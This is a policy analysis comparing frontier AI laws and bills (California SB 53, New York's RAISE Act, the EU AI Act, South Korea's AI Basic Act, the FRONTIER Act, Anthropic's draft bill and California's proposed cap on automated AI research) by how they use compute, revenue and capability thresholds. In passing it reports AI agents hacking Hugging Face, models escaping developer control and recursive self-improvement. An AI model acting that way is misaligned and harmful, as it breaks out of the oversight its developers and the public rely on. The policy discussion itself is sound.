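If Bonta's account is right, California learned the number of incidents from an investigation that began after an attack made headlines, not from SB 53's reporting system. The state could still act, but under laws with no provisions specific to AI, so a judge will have to decide what safeguards would have been adequate.

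The penalties in SB 53 are also small for the companies it targets. The National Law Review puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. The developers who face it each have revenue above $500 million a year, so one fine would cost them less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By December, it was reasonable to conclude that the law was better at getting companies to publish safety plans than at finding out whether they followed them.

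### Compute, data and capability rules compared

| | Compute rule | Data rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must see | Training logs, model size, token count and chip records | The dataset, its sources, and the filters and synthetic text the developer used | The model itself, with safeguards off, and full test records |
| Who holds the evidence | The developer, and a cloud provider if it rents chips | Almost always the developer alone | The developer, until it gives testers access |
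| Cost of checking | Low: a few engineers and accountants | Low for a missing summary, very high for a false one | High: scarce experts, computing time and sometimes laboratory trials |
| Easiest way to avoid it | Distil a larger model, or count fewer operations near the threshold | Describe the data vaguely, or restate forbidden material as synthetic text | Test with little effort, or choose a lenient auditor |
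| Clear enough for a court? | Yes, if the law says which operations count | Probably for a list of required disclosures, less so for a ban on "hazardous" data | Only if the law or an agency defines the ability, the test and the passing level |

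## How do laws and bills since the veto combine inputs, capabilities and company size?

Regulators can check compute more easily than capability, but capability is a better indicator of danger. Since 2024, most lawmakers have used compute to decide which developers to regulate and capability to decide what those developers must do. Many have also added a test of company size, so that the heaviest duties fall on firms that can afford them.

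### The advice Newsom asked for

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their job was to develop an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the models, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). Newsom had used almost the same words in his veto letter. The group published a draft in March 2025 and, after public comment, released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June.

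Li and her colleagues compared triggers based on the developer's size, the cost of making a model (including compute), the model's test results, and its effects once people use it. They were wary of general tests of developer size, because a revenue threshold might cover a supermarket chain that trains a modest model and miss a new laboratory with an advanced one. They thought compute was the most attractive cost measure, but that legislators should usually combine it with others. They also advised legislators to match each threshold to the rule's purpose and to plan for updating it.

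Newsom had questioned whether a threshold should be based on cost and compute. His own experts said it could be, as long as compute was not the only measure.

### How SB 53 used the advice

The Legislature cited the report in the findings of SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to AGORA's copy of the text, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained or started to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue alone does not bring a company under the law, which fits the experts' caution about developer size.

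Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. The developer must report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

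These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
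- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Large developers, rather than the state, set the capability thresholds. Each must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does if so.

This gives companies a reason to promise less in the legal document than they intend to do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another "for real". A more innocent explanation is that a company may want to keep experimenting with ambitious policies without risking a fine each time it changes one. In either case, the state may be unable to enforce the policy that the company actually follows.

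SB 53 counts later training along with the original run, and it handles fine-tuning more neatly than SB 1047 did. If a startup downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22, the result is still a frontier model. But on the most natural reading, the startup is not a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations. The drawback is that a company would also have no duties if it added 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to the same model, even though this could make the model far better at hacking.

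SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department has to consider whether a company could know before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result. Those criteria favour compute and revenue over capability tests. The department can only recommend changes, so the 10^26 threshold stays until the Legislature passes another bill, whereas under SB 1047 a state agency would have set new compute thresholds itself.

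### New York, Illinois, Europe and South Korea

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a threshold based on compute and training cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and assigns oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

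CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, as similar to SB 53. The sponsors of a federal bill group SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes on frontier safety.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | How the trigger can change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, report incidents | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | In force since January 2026 |
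| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | The legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act's strictest class | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | The Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks | Duties apply to new models since August 2025 |
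| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, with further conditions on the technology and its risks | Assess and reduce risks over the system's life, monitor and respond to incidents | The government, by decree | In force since January 2026 |

The EU relies on capability more than the American states do. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the strictest class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

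To rebut the presumption that 10^25 operations create, a provider has to submit evidence, such as benchmark results, with its two-week notification to the Commission. The evidence must show that the model's particular characteristics mean it does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission refuses and designates the model, the provider can ask for a new assessment after six months, but needs new reasons.

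When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, and the compute, cost or energy used in training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use;
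- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

So an input that doesn't trigger the rules automatically can still count as evidence later. This makes the EU's system the most flexible of the four, but a developer whose model used less than 10^25 operations can't predict whether it will be designated, because the annex doesn't assign weights to its criteria. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a specialised model for redesigning viruses would stay outside the class however dangerous it was.

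South Korea's statute doesn't specify a compute threshold. The government set it at 10^26 operations in a decree, which it can change faster than a parliament can amend a law. The decree also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, so a developer can exceed the compute threshold and still fall outside the duties. In practice the threshold is a minimum, since a model below it is exempt however dangerous it is.

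### Regulating companies instead of models

All these laws first define which models they cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed starting with companies instead, covering those that spend a large amount each year on AI research or compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that customers no longer use a single model in isolation. A product may connect several models to other software and give them a lot of computing power, so its abilities depend on much more than one training run. They also think an agency would find it hard to keep a compute threshold up to date.

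Some dangers aren't tied to any particular model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a rival might steal the methods for training the next model. A rule about the company can require it to guard against these dangers, which rules about models address only indirectly. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because financial products change too quickly for product-by-product rules.

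The approach is practical because the group is small. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They also think the main task for now is to help governments and the public learn how serious the risks are, and these firms have the most information to share.

Events since then have strengthened the case for company-based regulation. Some of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, but Anthropic is clearly a large AI developer. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company-based law would have applied without any dispute over how much compute the model had used.

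Entity-based rules may miss a small firm that builds a dangerous model. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to develop today and the cost falls sixfold each year, in line with Ho and colleagues' estimate for compute. Two years later, another company could develop it for about $28 million. A $1 billion spending threshold would miss that company, just as a fixed compute threshold would miss its model. But the spending threshold would still cover the original developer, however efficient it became, so entity-based rules hold up better for leading companies than for those that follow.

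Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions from investors may sell nothing for years while it trains an extremely capable model, and a large retailer may have enormous revenue but only a small, harmless research team. This is a good reason to prefer Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test to SB 53's revenue test. Spending is imperfect too, because it includes a lot of harmless research and companies have some freedom in how they classify their costs.

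Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that their approach should be the only one, and they set aside specialised systems. A legislature that adopted it would still need another measure for the small firm with the virus model, such as a rule about hazardous biological data.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill combines compute with company size. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with the same 10^26 operations as SB 53, then adds two higher tiers:

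- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office explains that each tier adds to the duties of the one below. Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. Large developers would also follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers would also need a federally licensed evaluator to assess them continuously.

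The evaluator would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is closer to a risk threshold than anything in SB 53. But a model with very large economic benefits could pass despite a serious chance of disaster, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either the benefits or the risk.

The use of the government's emergency power also depends on capability and risk, while compute determines which developers it covers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

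The bill's tiers depend entirely on compute, revenue and spending. Inputs therefore trigger obligations, but the bill doesn't limit how much compute or data anyone may use. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do. That description fits the emergency orders and much of what developers would have to assess, but not the tiers.

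The worst part of the design is how it updates the thresholds. A new official in the Commerce Department would review them at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. The bill requires this official to account for improvements in algorithms and to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. As algorithms improve, the evidence will often support lower thresholds, which only Congress could set.

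The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers for risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting. If a threshold of 10^26 operations proved too high, California might be unable to lower its own while it waited for Congress to act.

A smaller flaw is that the bill counts money for security and evaluation as "AI-related development expenditures", so a company that spent more on safety would move closer to the next tier. This would rarely matter at thresholds of $1 billion or $10 billion, but Congress could fix it by excluding those costs.

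The FRONTIER Act is stronger than SB 53 on incident reporting because it would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. This would cover the Hugging Face hack if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The bill, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill might join a larger package for a floor vote in December. Congress had not enacted it by early December. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks.

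### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) has a wider trigger. It would cover a company that develops models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

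The company had previously discussed lower revenue figures in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which gave the examples of $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending.

The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending for its higher tiers, while Anthropic requires only one of them. Three invented companies show how much this difference matters, assuming each has kept the same revenue and spending for three years.

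| Company | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory: a model of 3 × 10^26 operations, $10 million in yearly revenue, $2 billion in yearly AI spending | Lighter duties only | Lighter duties only | Covered |
| Efficient laboratory: no model above 6 × 10^25 operations, $3 billion in yearly AI revenue, $4 billion in yearly AI spending | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
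| Biology startup: a virus model of 2 × 10^24 operations, $5 million in yearly revenue, $20 million in yearly AI spending | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The new laboratory would have spent $6 billion in three years but earned only $30 million, so it would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's large tier. Anthropic's version handles both laboratories better. None of the three covers the biology startup.

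Anthropic's framework also uses inputs mainly to trigger duties. Those duties concern four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. One security provision deals with training data, since it would create channels for developers to report attempts by others to distil their models.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill, based on the framework, that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would give the government less power than the FRONTIER Act would. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model, and could succeed only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim's (2026) *Anthropic’s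 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* adds that the judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model in use.

The draft would also override state frontier laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. This is risky because the relation between compute and capability changes every year, and neither the states nor a federal agency could adjust the rule.

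There is a case for limiting the department's power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. But he pointed out that those are the powers a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry, because it had lost the use of two models for almost three weeks in June. But a court could guard against abuse by reviewing an order quickly after it took effect. Making the government win its case first would be too slow when a model might already be out of control.

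Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He promised to narrow the clause overriding state law and said the company was working on stricter incident reporting. He also noted that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally and would require a report if a model broke containment and reached outside systems. Anthropic describes the text as a discussion draft.

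### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Dario Amodei went further than his company's draft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants in legislation:

- Developers must assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they begin using it internally and when they release it.
- A government body or an approved third party must test and audit models, and the authorities must be able to block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
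- Independent evaluators must have access close to that of employees.
- A developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
- Models that reach certain levels of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop their training or use.

Amodei would apply these principles to companies whose models have capabilities at or near the frontier. Under the last principle, capability determines both when a duty applies and what it requires, which SB 53 leaves to each company's own framework. A legislature would still need to choose the tests and capability levels. Because one duty begins when training starts, the legislature would probably also need a compute or spending threshold so developers know in advance whether they are covered.

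Unlike the other rules, the waiting period restricts an input to the next model, namely research done by the latest one. Suppose a laboratory finishes a much stronger model every 120 days and would normally start using it immediately to help develop the next. A 60-day wait would leave 60 days for that work, and a 90-day wait would leave 30. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which would leave 106. The laboratory could keep using the previous model during the wait, so its research would continue, but more slowly.

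A lot depends on what counts as "much more capable". On Anthropic's own index, its models gained about 16 points in six months of 2026, but none gained more than five points over the previous model. If a law required a wait only after a ten-point jump between one model and the next, none of these models would have triggered it. Legislators could solve this by measuring the gain since the last waiting period instead.

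Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. This conflicts with the draft bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn. No bill yet contains all five principles from his essay, although Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January while it improves security and alignment.

### California's proposed limit on automated research

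California's latest recommendations, in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, give inputs their most ambitious role so far. Its expert advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, according to the governor's announcement of 18 November, which Random Lengths News reprinted.

Much of the plan concerns capability and risk. Developers would have to show that they could shut their models down in an emergency, and the state could order a shutdown if a company failed to contain a dangerous system. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports.

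The new element is a requirement that companies tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much they give to AI systems that do AI research. Wiblin explains that the state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. The aim is to control recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement.

The compute thresholds in SB 1047 and SB 53 only identify developers. California's cap would limit what a company does with its chips, regardless of the size of any single run. It would also cover the experiments that a training threshold leaves out.

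The reports could be valuable even without a cap. METR attributed the recent acceleration at Anthropic mostly to the company's use of AI in its own research. That acceleration did not show up in training compute, but a regulator with quarterly figures might have seen the company shift computing power towards automated research.

A cap set as a share of a company's chips, though, allows more automated research as the company buys more chips. If a company has 100,000 chips and the state allows it to use 20% of them for automated research, buying another 100,000 doubles the permitted amount from 20,000 chips to 40,000. More efficient AI researchers would have a similar effect, because they could run better experiments on the same chips. An absolute limit would deal with the extra chips but not the efficiency gain, so the state would have to keep revising it.

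Defining when an AI is doing the research will be harder still. If an engineer asks an AI agent to design ten experiments, approves two and lets it run them, legislators have to decide whether the AI or the engineer is doing the research. Companies could relabel AI research as human research by adding a brief human approval to each step. Wiblin, who considers the cap the most important part of the plan, warns that legislators must write a definition that prevents such relabeling. Chip records alone won't be enough to tell who did the research, because they show how long a machine ran but not who chose the experiment.

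The proposal is therefore promising as a reporting duty, but it is uncertain whether it would work as a limit. A sensible bill could require reports immediately, use the first few to improve the definition, and let the state impose a cap in an emergency even if the definition still had flaws.

None of this is law yet. The Legislature returns on 7 December, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the plan's standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown power, but did not mention the cap. Companies might challenge a law in court, arguing that it violates free speech or regulates activity outside California.

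Congress is less likely to override state AI laws than it was. Wiblin reports that it has little appetite for doing so before the new members take their seats in January. A strong federal law would also be difficult to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he calculates that supporters could probably find the 60 votes needed to pass an AI bill in the Senate, but would struggle to find the 67 votes there and 290 in the House needed to override a veto by President Trump.

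California's own timetable may be the bigger obstacle. A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house. Becerra could instead call a special session, where a bill would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.
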